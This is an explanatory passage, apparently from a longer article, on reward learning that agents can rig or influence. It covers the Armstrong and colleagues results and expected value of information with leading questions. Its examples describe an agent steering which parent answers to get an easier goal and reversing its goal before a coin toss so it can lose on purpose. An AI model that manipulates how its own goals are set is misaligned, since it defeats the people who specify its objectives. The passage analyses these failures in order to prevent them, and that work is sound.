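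| Each parent's answer is an independent 50–50 chance | Can change the answer, but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

In the last case, the child asks the mother and receives a reward of 10. It would still ask her if reaching her reduced its reward by 2 and reaching the father reduced it by nothing, because 8 is more than 1. Yet a child already committed to either career would lose those 2 and gain nothing by reaching the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss by the standard of every goal it might adopt.

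A process is unriggable if no policy changes the expected reward function. That prevents an agent from pushing the odds towards an easier goal, but it doesn't prevent all manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal.

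Uninfluenceable learning excludes this too. It requires the true reward R to depend only on facts about the environment μ, so that the agent's history of actions and observations h provides evidence about those facts and does nothing else:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process is equivalent on average to an uninfluenceable one. They also present a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

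If the person's utility function is a fixed fact and the learner treats answers as evidence about it, a learner using standard EVOI cannot expect any question to move its beliefs in a particular direction, because its average posterior equals its current belief. This no longer holds if designers define the goal as whatever the person ends up saying, since a leading question can then change the goal itself.

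Leading questions can still mislead a learner when the goal is fixed, if its response model ignores the effect of wording. Suppose 90% of users say yes to "You'd like the premium plan, wouldn't you?" whether or not they want the plan. If the response model includes this bias, the question has an EVOI of zero. If the model instead treats 90% of answers as correct, the learner counts each yes as strong evidence and may recommend the plan to users who don't want it.

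The condition is hardest to meet when people form their preferences during the conversation. There may then be no fixed utility function to learn, and somebody has to decide whether the learner should serve the preferences people had before it asked or the ones they have afterwards.
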